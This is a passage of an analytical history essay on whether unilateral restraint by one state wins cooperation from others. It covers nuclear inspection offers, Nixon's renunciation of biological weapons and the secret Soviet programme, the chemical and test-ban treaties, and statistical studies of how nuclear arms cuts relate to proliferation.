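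The Soviet Union obtained inspection of West German plants, one of its main aims, without opening any of its own. American diplomats pointed out the double standard. One told his Soviet counterpart that Moscow was hardly in a position to insist on IAEA inspection for others when it refused all controls itself. The Soviet Union still got most of what it wanted, which appears to be a clear counterexample to the strong claim.

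But the Soviet Union may have been relying on American and British offers to accept inspection. Canada and West Germany dropped their demand for universal inspection because Moscow would not agree to it, and both asked for those offers instead. If all three nuclear powers in the negotiations had refused inspection, the allies might have held out longer. A state can apparently avoid binding itself if a negotiating partner agrees to be bound instead.

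Once Article III was settled, West Germany found new reasons to hesitate. One of its diplomats said in late January that the article was largely satisfactory. In February his government asked Johnson for a "solemn declaration" that the United States would keep forces ready to defend Europe. It worried that members could leave NATO from 1969, while the new treaty would bind West Germany for 25 years. By April the American ambassador was reporting that Kiesinger's party, the Christian Democrats, worried about the country's security, European unity and Soviet interference, but he did not mention unequal inspections.

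This does not make the original complaint a pretext, because Brandt had asked for something specific and withdrew part of his demand in exchange for it. But unequal treatment was only one of several objections, and removing it left the others in place.

India is a clearer example of the limits of such offers. American diplomats told the Indian government that the two offers should ease any fear of commercial discrimination. The head of India's atomic energy commission still opposed signing, partly because the treaty would leave China free to build up its nuclear forces, and India never joined.

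### Why West Germany and Japan eventually joined

West Germany, Italy and Japan did not sign the treaty when it opened for signature in July 1968. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) show that West Germany was still undecided despite special American assurances, and that there was strong unhappiness in Italy over the "second-class status" of countries without nuclear weapons. Italy signed in January 1969, West Germany that November and Japan in February 1970. West Germany and Italy did not ratify the treaty until May 1975, and Japan followed in June 1976.

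The concessions to Euratom explain these dates better than Johnson's offer does. The Euratom countries without nuclear weapons delayed ratification until they had negotiated satisfactory terms with the IAEA. The agreement they signed in April 1973 kept Euratom's inspectors in place. Japan then insisted on terms as good as Euratom's and ratified after securing them. These governments all ratified years before the IAEA started inspecting American plants under Johnson's offer.

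That comparison does not prove that the offer was worthless, because the allies may have trusted Johnson's promise without needing to see it carried out. If so, the offer removed an obstacle in 1967, and the Euratom terms determined the timing of ratification. I think this reading best fits Brandt's letter, in which he treated the American promise as part of a bargain and the protection of Euratom as a condition he would not give up.

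American security promises mattered too, though probably less than the West Germans wanted. Washington said that a fundamental change in the NATO guarantee would justify leaving the treaty, and it was willing to reaffirm its commitments when the treaty was signed, but Bonn replied that this was not enough. The Soviet Union also applied pressure. In talks on renouncing force, it wanted a separate West German pledge not to acquire nuclear weapons, but would drop this demand if West Germany joined the treaty. Brandt, who wanted better relations with Moscow, became chancellor in October 1969 and signed within weeks.

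The Euratom countries also depended on American nuclear fuel, and Article III barred suppliers from selling it to states without nuclear weapons unless the material was under inspection. Belgium repeatedly asked for an assurance that supplies would continue if Euratom's talks with the IAEA failed. The United States said only that it did not expect the talks to fail. A government that resented unequal inspections could still have accepted them because it needed the fuel.

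### Thirteen years to carry out the promise

The American agreement with the IAEA took effect in December 1980, thirteen years after Johnson's speech. His condition caused part of the delay, because the treaty entered into force only in 1970 and the IAEA then had to work out inspection agreements with other countries. The United States signed its agreement in 1977, but the Senate did not approve it until 1980. Britain's agreement had taken effect in 1978.

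The United States listed more than 200 plants as eligible for inspection, but the IAEA inspected only a handful at a time because it had a limited budget and little reason to spend it on a country that already had nuclear weapons. By the 2010s it was regularly inspecting just one American site, a plutonium store in South Carolina. In practice, German and Japanese companies bore a much heavier inspection burden than their American competitors. Their governments had feared this in 1967, but they had long since ratified the treaty by the time regular inspections in the United States were down to one site.

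The other nuclear powers eventually made similar agreements. France's took effect in 1981, the Soviet Union's in 1985 and China's in 1989. These countries may have been following the American example, but each could choose which plants to offer, and none had to limit its weapons.

### Making inspection a condition of sale

The United States also spread inspections by refusing to sell to countries that did not accept them. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. From 1980, American companies could export reactors and fuel to a country without nuclear weapons only if the IAEA inspected all of that country's peaceful nuclear activities, including plants the country had built itself.

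After the Indian test, the main exporting countries had begun to coordinate their policies in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The guidelines they published in 1978 required inspection only of the items they sold. France and West Germany opposed requiring full inspection because they were competing for reactor orders and some promising customers refused it.

Buyers could therefore still turn to other suppliers despite the American law. When the United States stopped supplying fuel to India's Tarapur power station, France took over. In 1979, Argentina chose a West German reactor over a cheaper one from Canada, which had adopted a rule similar to the American law. For more than a decade, opponents of going first could have cited these cases as clear support for their view, because the strict suppliers lost business and their rivals did not adopt similar rules.

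Several changes ended the delay. Reactor orders had dwindled, so exporters had fewer sales to lose. Scandals over sensitive exports had embarrassed West Germany, which announced in 1990 that it would require full inspection for new contracts. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme with the help of imported equipment. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa accepted full inspection around the same time, so a strict rule would drive away few customers. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted full inspection as a condition of new sales.

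The Iraqi shock led to the new rule more through embarrassment than logic. The rule would not have stopped Iraq, because Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty long before and already accepted inspection of all the material it declared.

The supplier rule counts against the strong claim, because the United States helped establish a condition for its customers that it never fully met itself. The counterexample is imperfect because by 1992 the United States had opened its civil plants to inspection and had restricted its own exporters for over a decade. Those exporters' sacrifice kept the idea alive, but other suppliers adopted the rule only when they had little to lose by it. In 2008 the group exempted India from the rule at the urging of the United States.

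## The United States gives up biological weapons, 1969

Johnson's offer of nuclear inspections did not require the United States to give up any weapons. Two years later his successor, Richard Nixon, gave up the country's biological weapons without waiting for any other country to do the same. A treaty banning biological weapons followed in 1972, and more than 180 states have since joined it. That looks like a success for going first, except that the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most, signed the treaty while secretly expanding its own programme.

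In 1968, before Nixon took office, Britain circulated a working paper proposing a separate treaty to ban biological weapons, according to The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018). Governments had usually dealt with biological and chemical weapons together since the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits using either in war but lets states make and store them. Britain presented a draft treaty at the disarmament talks in Geneva on 10 July 1969. The United States supported separating the two, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*. The United States argued that many states kept chemical weapons to deter attacks and would not give them up without reliable assurance that others had done so, whereas biological weapons presented fewer difficulties.

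The Soviet Union and its allies replied on 19 September with a draft that covered both chemical and biological weapons. They warned that a separate biological ban might intensify the chemical arms race. Their position was also convenient, because any debate about chemical weapons embarrassed the United States, which had never ratified the Geneva Protocol and was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

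### A weapon that few commanders wanted

Soon after taking office, Nixon ordered the first review of chemical and biological weapons policy in over 15 years. *US Policies on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the report that the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group completed on 10 November, stressed the same distinction between the two kinds of weapons that Britain had drawn. The review found no compelling military advantage in biological weapons.

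In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, explains why Fort Detrick, the army's biological laboratory in Maryland, had great trouble getting any of the armed services to want its weapons. A commander planning an air attack had to know how many planes to send, which depended on how much of an agent it took to infect a person. The army had found the infectious dose for tularemia, a bacterial disease, by infecting hundreds of volunteers and then treating them, but as far as Meselson knows, the air force still did not buy the weapon.

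Meselson also had an argument based on cost, which applied however well the weapons worked. An officer at Fort Detrick had told him that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so Meselson concluded that the United States had good reason to keep other countries from acquiring a cheap alternative. He made this argument to Henry Kissinger, a friend from Harvard who had become Nixon's national security adviser.

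In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (25 November 1969), Nixon renounced all methods of biological warfare, limited research to defence and asked the Pentagon how to dispose of existing stocks. He endorsed the principles of the British draft and promised to submit the Geneva Protocol to the Senate. He hoped that "the examples we set today" would contribute to peace, but assured Americans that the decision would not leave them open to surprise by an enemy who ignored such restraints. His speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying privately that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

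The United States, with its large nuclear arsenal, therefore gave up fairly little, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option open and secret field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a huge scale. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the renunciation as an attempt to mislead other countries into thinking that biological weapons had little military use. If so, Nixon was trying to influence other countries' beliefs about the weapons more than their beliefs about American intentions.

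The announcement was also weak evidence of those intentions, because a president who meant to continue the program in secret could have made the same speech. Nixon's order gave foreigners no right to check. The government did let American and foreign journalists watch the destruction of the stocks, which would have been expensive to do just for show, but their presence could not rule out hidden stocks.

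### The exception for toxins

Nixon's order left open what to do about toxins, which are poisons that living things produce and chemists can sometimes make. The Joint Chiefs wanted to class them as chemical weapons and keep them. The State Department wanted to renounce them altogether. In his paper for the president, Kissinger favoured a compromise that would have allowed toxins made by chemists.

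Meselson wrote a memorandum for Kissinger that included a section on the president's authority and credibility. It repeated a question from a *Washington Post* editorial about how a president could renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism. On 14 February 1970 the White House announced that the ban would cover toxins. Kissinger later told Meselson that the section on credibility was the only part that had mattered to Nixon.

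This is a second-hand memory, told more than fifty years later by the man who wrote the memorandum. It is still rare evidence of a leader widening a restraint because an exception would have made him look insincere. According to Meselson, nobody close to Nixon valued toxins much, so the president could protect his credibility while giving up little.

### Why the Soviet Union changed its position

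Canada, Sweden and Britain, the first states to follow the American example, were easy cases. They declared that they had no biological weapons and did not intend to make any.

The Soviet Union continued to favour a single treaty for another sixteen months, and the records of the Geneva talks show no early change in its position. In April 1970, its allies Hungary, Mongolia and Poland were still adding a safeguard clause to the joint draft (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, *CCD/PV.464*). Later that year, the Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, welcomed a memorandum by twelve non-aligned states, many of which also favoured a single treaty (*CCD/PV.493*).

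On 30 March 1971, the Soviet Union and its allies introduced a draft limited to biological weapons and toxins. *Germ warfare pact nearer*, a newspaper report from that August, called this a "sudden change in policy". *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, sent to Kissinger on 30 March, said the change apparently rested, among other things, on an assumption that the United States would soon ratify the Geneva Protocol. Roshchin had hinted earlier that ratification would make such a shift possible.

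Guhin was inferring a motive from a diplomat's hint, which is weaker evidence than a Soviet document would be. If he was right, Moscow responded mainly to the promise about the Protocol, which Nixon had made in the same statement as the renunciation. The Soviet Union had joined the Protocol in the 1920s, so it was asking the United States to accept a rule it already accepted. This supports the weak claim, but it supports the strong one less because Moscow acted before the United States was bound. Senators held up both treaties in a dispute over tear gas and herbicides, and the United States did not ratify the Protocol until January 1975.

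Better relations between the superpowers may also explain the change. The *Preface* by the State Department's Office of the Historian describes the multilateral arms talks of these years as "fundamentally U.S.-Soviet dialogues". The two governments were working towards détente, and it was easy to cooperate on a treaty covering weapons that the United States no longer wanted.

Supporting the treaty was especially easy because it would not provide for inspections. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger told Nixon that neither the British nor the Soviet draft included on-site verification. All the American agencies accepted this because they thought effective inspections would have to be extraordinarily intrusive, for the United States as well as the Soviet Union, and that a complaints procedure was adequate for weapons of questionable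 use. Kissinger added that binding other countries to a policy the United States had "already adopted unilaterally" was in the American interest.

Opponents of going first could point to this memorandum. Since the United States had already disarmed, almost any Soviet promise looked like a gain, so Washington had little reason to hold out for a better one. But a tougher negotiator probably would not have got inspections, and holding out for them would more likely have led to no treaty. Moscow had long resisted inspections on its own territory, and the American agencies did not want them at home either.

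The two governments submitted identical drafts on 5 August 1971. The UN General Assembly commended the treaty on 16 December by 110 votes to none, with France abstaining because it thought the controls inadequate. France nevertheless banned biological weapons by domestic law the following June. China had stayed out of the negotiations and called the treaty a "sham". The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975.

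### A treaty's text and a rival's conduct

The American decisions clearly influenced the treaty's terms. In its draft of March 1971, the Soviet Union dropped the joint ban and adopted most of the important ideas in the British draft that Washington supported. The treaty also bans toxins, although Meselson recalls that Britain had wanted to classify them as chemical weapons so that it could keep them. The United States would have found it hard to ask for a ban on toxins if Nixon had kept an exception for them in American policy.

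Getting a rival to comply with a treaty is much harder than shaping the treaty's text. A government that intends to cheat can accept almost any wording if nobody will inspect its laboratories, and signing may even help it by making other countries less suspicious.

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s and decided to expand the programme at about the time it was negotiating the ban. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, says that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, within weeks of the General Assembly's vote. A new organisation called Biopreparat posed as a civilian enterprise while its scientists used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses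 more useful as weapons. *Biohazard*, a memoir by Ken Alibek, a former Biopreparat leader, describes stocks of hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox.

The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons program secret for a long time. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American analysts went back over satellite images and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site there, according to the National Security Archive. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Britain and the United States learned much more when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Even then, Soviet leaders were still debating how to maintain the cover-up, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010). Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted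 the violation in 1992. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia has gone back to denying it.

Meselson still thinks that a treaty without verification is worth having. A Soviet negotiator once told him that when a committee considers a secret weapons programme, somebody from the foreign ministry can ask what will happen if other governments find out. The Soviet case shows how weak this restraint can be, because the leaders clearly worried about discovery but responded by hiding the programme better.

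### Whether Moscow believed that the American programme had ended

Soviet officials had some reason to doubt Nixon, and some of them stood to gain from doubting him. Zilinskas gives the best account of their thinking, but he has to infer much of it because the Soviet documents remain classified and the former weapons scientists he and a colleague interviewed had not been senior enough to know how the leadership decided.

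In his account, the expansion owed much to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics, and Ovchinnikov apparently saw weapons as the surest way to get the field funded. His case was stronger if Soviet leaders feared that the United States was secretly developing genetically engineered weapons too. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, had a similar interest in sustaining that fear.

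Smirnov also had opponents inside the Ministry of Defence, who considered biological weapons ineffective and unnecessary for a country with a growing nuclear force. Zilinskas suggests that the American decision might have strengthened their view. Nixon may have wanted that kind of influence, in which a rival's officers conclude that the weapons are not worth having, but Smirnov's side won.

Scientists in the Soviet programme had to attend briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the United States was still working on offensive biological weapons. Some found the briefings crude. Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officials must have known from their own reports that the American programme had closed, but may not have told decision-makers. The decision-makers may have heard that the army had closed its laboratories and moved the work to universities and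 private companies, which was difficult to disprove.

In August 1972 four Soviet officials, led by the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former American weapons facilities that were becoming cancer laboratories. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. His government had already decided to expand its biological weapons program, so even a thorough tour could not have prevented that decision.

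American conduct later gave the doubters some evidence. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and a little cobra venom, against Nixon's order. Richard Helms, the agency's director in 1970, testified that he had ordered the toxins destroyed. The heads of all federal agencies then certified that they had complied with the treaty by 26 December 1975, the deadline for destroying stocks. The CIA's stock was tiny and came to light years after the Soviet decision, so it cannot have caused the expansion. But it shows that a president's public promise can be broken without the president knowing.

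American intelligence may also have deliberately encouraged Soviet suspicions. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff 2000) describes a deception campaign that fed Moscow false reports that a secret American biological programme had survived Nixon's order. One channel was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general working for the Americans. Soviet leaders stepped up their own biological weapons work in January 1973, around the time such reports reached them. The reports may have helped to keep the Soviet programme growing, but they are less likely to have started it, unless similar ones had arrived before the end of 1971. If Garthoff is right, one part of the American government was undermining the signal the president had sent.

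It is therefore uncertain how many Soviet leaders sincerely disbelieved Nixon. Inspections would have helped regardless, because they could have reassured the sincere doubters and made it harder for the others to invent an American threat.

### The chemical weapons pledge of May 1991

Separating the two kinds of weapons left chemical weapons for later negotiations, which lasted into the 1990s. One obstacle was that the United States wanted to keep the right to retaliate with chemical weapons, and to keep 2% of its stock until every country capable of making them had joined the treaty. Other delegations objected that this would give some members privileges over the rest, much as West Germany had objected to unequal nuclear inspections.

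On 13 May 1991 President George H. W. Bush dropped both demands. He said the United States would renounce chemical weapons even in retaliation and destroy its entire stock within ten years, once the treaty was in force. Negotiators in Geneva finished the text in September 1992, after more than two decades of talks.

Unlike Nixon, Bush made his promise conditional on the treaty, so other governments still had to agree to the treaty to get the full benefit. The timing suggests the pledge helped, since it removed a specific objection and agreement followed within sixteen months. But the Cold War was also ending, and the Gulf War had just drawn attention back to Iraq's chemical weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990 to stop production and make deep cuts. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the older American weapons in 1985, so Bush was partly promising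 what American law already required.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also provides for inspections. Meselson says that the chemical industry wanted to improve its reputation, and that Monsanto and DuPont released employees to help work out how inspectors could visit a factory without harming its business. In 2017, inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stock of about 40,000 tonnes, partly with money from the United States and other countries. Western governments concluded that Russian agents had used a nerve agent in England in 2018, so compliance was still incomplete. Even so, inspections and foreign money achieved far more than the biological treaty had.

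### The United States rejects biological inspections, 2001

In 1994, members of the biological treaty set up a group to draft a legally binding protocol that would fix the treaty's main weakness. By 2001 the group's chairman had produced a text under which states would declare relevant laboratories and factories and accept visits to them. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft and that further changes would not make it acceptable.

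The Bush administration argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. It also feared that visits would expose American defensive research and companies' trade secrets. The first objection has some merit. Even Meselson, who wants a protocol, warns that if critics could show it was useless, it might do more harm than good by revealing how easy it was to get away with cheating.

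He finds the worry about trade secrets less convincing. He says the pharmaceutical manufacturers' association opposed visits without consulting the heads of its member companies. After the United States had withdrawn from the talks, Roy Vagelos, who had run the drug company Merck, told him that he would have welcomed verification because the valuable secrets were in research laboratories, not factories.

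The group worked by consensus, so the American refusal was enough to stop it. That December the United States also proposed ending the group's mandate, and the treaty's members had to suspend their review conference for a year. Dando and Whitby (2025) describe two decades of stalemate. They report that American officials had not all agreed that verification was impossible, and that the administration had not seriously studied alternatives.

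The United States had long since given up biological weapons and made them a crime at home, but this did not persuade other states to accept its view of the protocol. The United States did not need to persuade them, because it could block the text. Other governments could have gone ahead without it, as they had with the landmine ban, but did not. An inspection system would have been worth much less to them without the country that had the largest biotechnology industry.

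The refusal also made it easy for other states to look cooperative. Dando and Whitby note that some states that had seemed to stall during the negotiations became enthusiastic supporters of verification after the United States rejected it. They could support inspections with little risk of having to accept them. The stalemate began to ease only in 2022, when the United States told a review conference that members should look again at how to strengthen the treaty and reassure one another. The conference set up a working group to discuss this, which gave those states a chance to show whether their support for verification was sincere.

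## Nuclear arms cuts and other states' support for non-proliferation

Researchers can test statistically whether other states behaved differently as the US nuclear stockpile grew and shrank, because the United States has published the stockpile's size for every year since 1945. No such test is possible for biological weapons. The stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and had fallen below 5,000 by 2011. Russia has also made very large cuts, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) credits arms control treaties with making them possible.

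Many supporters of nuclear arms cuts think the cuts also help stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They argue that if the countries with the largest arsenals disarm, other governments will be more willing to accept stricter inspections and to put pressure on states that break the rules.

The argument rests on Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which every member promises "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The early American and Soviet drafts contained no such promise. States without nuclear weapons insisted on it in return for giving up the option to build them, according to Scheinman (2021), in *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*. Most of these states now think Article VI obliges the nuclear powers to achieve disarmament as well as negotiate it, and the International Court of Justice took that view in a non-binding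 1996 opinion. Others regard disarmament as an aspiration, because the treaty sets no deadline for it and provides no way to verify it.

American politicians have argued for years about whether nuclear cuts win other states' support for non-proliferation. In 2009 Senator Jon Kyl and Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official, mocked the idea that the leaders of North Korea and Iran would give up their nuclear ambitions because Washington and Moscow had made cuts. The foreign policy analyst David Shorr replied that he knew nobody who believed this. He expected cuts to draw attention away from American policy and to win more support from other countries for pressure on Iran and North Korea. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Reductions and Nonproliferation* (2009), which recounts the exchange, also quotes a bipartisan commission set up by Congress. The commission saw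 no benefit from unilateral American cuts in dealing with North Korea and Iran, but it warned that some other nations might not support non-proliferation if the nuclear powers took no further agreed steps.

Governments find it easier to cut their arsenals by agreement than to cut first, because an agreement makes the rival cut too. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Cuts under such a treaty can show whether restraint by two rivals influences other states, but they show little about what one state can achieve by acting alone.

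### Kroenig's statistical test

Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, tested whether the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 was related to whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether states gave sensitive nuclear help to countries without them, and how governments voted on non-proliferation in the UN Security Council. He found no evidence that it was related to any of these. The result held when he measured American nuclear weapons in other ways and when he analysed parts of the data separately. Kroenig concluded that security, economic and political conditions drive these decisions, and that American nuclear posture explains little or nothing once he allows for them.

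A rough count of the states that built the bomb also supports neither the hope that cuts discourage proliferation nor the fear that they encourage it. Nine states have built one since the United States did. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China built theirs while the American arsenal was growing, and Israel probably did so at about its peak. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea followed while the arsenal was shrinking.

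There are also only nine nuclear powers, and a modest effect could easily go unnoticed in so few cases. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be as many as 20 by 1975, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

Adding more countries would not help much, because the size of the American arsenal in any given year is the same for all of them. The arsenal grew for about two decades and then mostly shrank. Over the same period, the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, the Cold War ended and nuclear technology became easier to obtain. Even a study of a hundred countries over 67 years would include only one long rise and one long fall in the arsenal.

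The 1990s show how hard the record is to interpret. Iran and North Korea advanced secret nuclear programmes in that decade and the next, while the United States and Russia were making deep cuts to their arsenals. But in the 1990s South Africa also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty after dismantling its weapons, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union. The IAEA also adopted the Additional Protocol in that decade, which gives inspectors more power to look for undeclared nuclear work. Scheinman calls the history largely inconclusive.

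Other explanations fit the individual cases better. *Nonproliferation, Security, and the Future U.S. Nuclear Posture* (2008) argues that regional threats and the strength of America's conventional forces have driven proliferation since the Cold War more than American nuclear policy has. A government that fears an American invasion gains little when the United States dismantles surplus warheads.

Later statistical work gives some reason to distrust an average over such a long period. The political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow built models of proliferation using data from one period at a time and tested how well they predicted proliferation in other periods. He found that the causes of proliferation have changed over time. The arsenal could therefore have mattered in some decades and not in others, though his finding doesn't show that it ever did.

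### Stockpiles and intentions

Knopf questioned this kind of test in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012), before Kroenig published his. In the Belfer Center's 2013 summary, *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, Knopf argues that warhead counts may be the wrong measure, because governments without nuclear weapons focus more on policies which suggest that the nuclear powers intend to keep theirs indefinitely. A country can scrap thousands of old warheads while paying for new ones designed to last for decades.

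A state's nuclear policy can also change while its number of warheads stays the same. New START expired in February 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the United States could now quickly load reserve warheads onto its missiles. This would make more weapons ready for use and probably alarm other governments, without enlarging the total stockpile.

Knopf lists five factors that could link nuclear arms cuts to other states' support for non-proliferation: states' security calculations, the rules and bargaining of the non-proliferation system, norms about nuclear weapons, domestic politics, and human psychology. He expects the link to be strong in some countries and absent in others. A state that worries only about a neighbour without nuclear weapons has little reason to care about cuts by the great powers. Indian leaders, however, have often cited China's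 weapons as a reason for having their own, so Chinese cuts might have influenced India even if American ones did not.

Scheinman provides some direct evidence of bargaining, reporting that states without nuclear weapons withhold support for new non-proliferation measures to extract commitments on disarmament. For years they have blocked proposals to make the Additional Protocol a legal standard and to discourage states from abusing the right to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This shows that they link the two issues, but not that they would accept the proposals if the nuclear powers disarmed faster. Some may simply dislike inspections and be using disarmament as an excuse.

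Knopf thinks the best reason to expect arms cuts to affect support for non-proliferation is that people resent unfairness. A government that believes the nuclear powers have broken their side of the bargain may refuse to help enforce the treaty, even though it would be worse off if more states had the bomb. West Germany had a similar grievance over unequal inspections in 1967, but it could say what offer would partly satisfy it. A demand for "more disarmament" is vaguer, so it is harder to meet and governments can more easily make it again.

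Even so, Knopf expects only a modest effect. He also considers whether cuts could backfire by making America's allies doubt its protection and build their own nuclear weapons. His research on security promises found that allies tend to judge them by the quality of their relations with Washington, including defence cooperation and regular consultation, rather than by the size of the American arsenal.

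### Reactions to the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review

The Obama administration signalled its intent to other states more clearly in April 2010, when it published its Nuclear Posture Review, which set out the purpose of American nuclear weapons. The administration promised not to use them against members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that had no nuclear weapons and were meeting their non-proliferation obligations, even if such a state attacked with chemical or biological weapons. It also argued that taking disarmament seriously would help the United States win support for stronger non-proliferation measures.

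Scott Sagan and Jane Vaynman edited a set of studies on how others reacted to the 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review. Nine cover individual countries, one covers NATO and one covers that year's conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The introduction, *Reviewing the Nuclear Posture Review* (2011), reports that most states responded fairly positively. China and India were more critical and stressed how much had stayed the same since the Bush administration's 2001 review. The study of Egypt records the complaint that Washington alone would decide which states were meeting their obligations.

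Governments can praise a policy without changing their own, so their later actions are better evidence. Britain made a very similar promise that October, but it is a close ally and was always likely to follow. In May the treaty's members agreed on a final document, which they had failed to do in 2005. The document encouraged states to accept the Additional Protocol but did not require them to.

The Security Council's June vote on new sanctions against Iran tested Shorr's prediction. Russia, which had signed New START two months earlier, voted in favour, as did China. Only Brazil and Turkey voted against. Neither had nuclear weapons, and both were among the governments that disarmament was supposed to impress. They had just negotiated their own nuclear deal with Iran and wanted to give it a chance. American disarmament may have improved their opinion of the United States, but it did not persuade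 them to vote for the sanctions.

India provides clearer evidence that a state with nuclear weapons will imitate American policy, though not that it will imitate restraint. Its 1999 draft nuclear doctrine copied the wording of an American promise from the 1980s almost exactly. After the 2001 American review gave nuclear weapons a part in deterring chemical and biological attacks, India added a similar exception to its policy of never using nuclear weapons first, which gave it more freedom to use them. *Reviewing the Nuclear Posture Review* traces the change to an Indian advisory board that brought the American ideas into the debate in New Delhi.

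### Average effects and single negotiations

Kroenig's result is a good reason not to expect American cuts alone to change how states in general behave. It is much weaker evidence about whether a particular concession will help in a particular negotiation. Suppose a cut made two of 20 governments more cooperative and one nervous ally less so, and had no effect on the other 17. The average would barely change, and a statistical study would probably find no effect. But if an agreement needed those two governments, the cut could still decide the outcome. An advocate who makes this argument about a real cut has to name such governments and show that they became more cooperative.

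The 1995 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty comes closest to meeting that standard. The treaty's initial 25-year term was ending, and its members had to decide how long to extend it. They made it permanent and called for a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996. In January 1995, the Clinton administration had prolonged its pause in testing and dropped its demand for a right to leave the test ban after ten years. The United States also lobbied hard for the extension, and many members would have supported it anyway. Still, the conference's decisions put the test ban alongside the extension, a connection that warhead counts would not show.

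A unilateral cut had also drawn a quick response in 1991. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and he asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar cuts and a one-year pause in nuclear testing. A recent failed coup in Moscow had made both governments worry about who controlled the Soviet weapons, which explains much of the speed. Neither side had a right to inspect the other's cuts, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises.

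Recent review conferences are harder to interpret. The 2015 conference failed over a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 one failed because Russia objected to passages about a Ukrainian nuclear plant that its troops had occupied. Members scheduled the 2026 conference for late April, less than three months after the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals. If nuclear arms cuts do affect other states' support for non-proliferation, states without nuclear weapons should have been especially reluctant to accept new duties then. But a war in Iran that spring gave them other reasons to disagree, so even an outright refusal would be weak evidence that New START's expiry mattered.

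The Quincy Institute reports that Russia and China have also turned against non-proliferation sanctions they once supported, while the old arms control agreements have ended without replacement. Worsening relations between the great powers could easily have caused both changes.

### How the pause in nuclear testing spread

Knopf thought ratifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would be an especially strong American signal. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, prohibits all nuclear explosions. The United States signed it but never ratified it. The country stopped testing in 1992, so it has gone more than thirty years without a test but has not accepted the full legal obligation.

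The Soviet Union had tried to lead by example earlier, in August 1985, when Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration refused and kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987, which is the outcome opponents of going first would predict.

Gorbachev's second testing pause, in October 1991, had more success. France stopped testing in April 1992. That autumn Congress passed a law that halted American tests for nine months, permitted a limited number after that, and banned testing from October 1996 unless another country tested. Bill Clinton extended the pause and never carried out the tests the law allowed.

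By 1991, the end of the Cold War had made testing less valuable and protests in Kazakhstan had closed the main Soviet test site, so Gorbachev gave up less by halting tests than he had in 1985. The United States could stop testing with little loss because it had already carried out more than 1,000 tests, about as many as all other countries combined. A worldwide ban would help preserve that lead.

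Britain stopped testing because it tested its weapons in Nevada and the American law closed the site to it, so Washington did not have to persuade London. China kept testing throughout Clinton's pause and stopped only in July 1996. France resumed in September 1995, despite protests across the Pacific, and finished its last series the following January. Both countries signed the test ban treaty in September 1996, after completing the tests they wanted. By then the treaty required them to give up little, so the American example probably had only a small influence on when they accepted the norm.

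India refused to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, objecting that it let the existing nuclear powers keep their arsenals. The treaty can take effect only when 44 named states, including India, have ratified it. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, although the United States had not tested for more than five years.

### The test ban without American ratification

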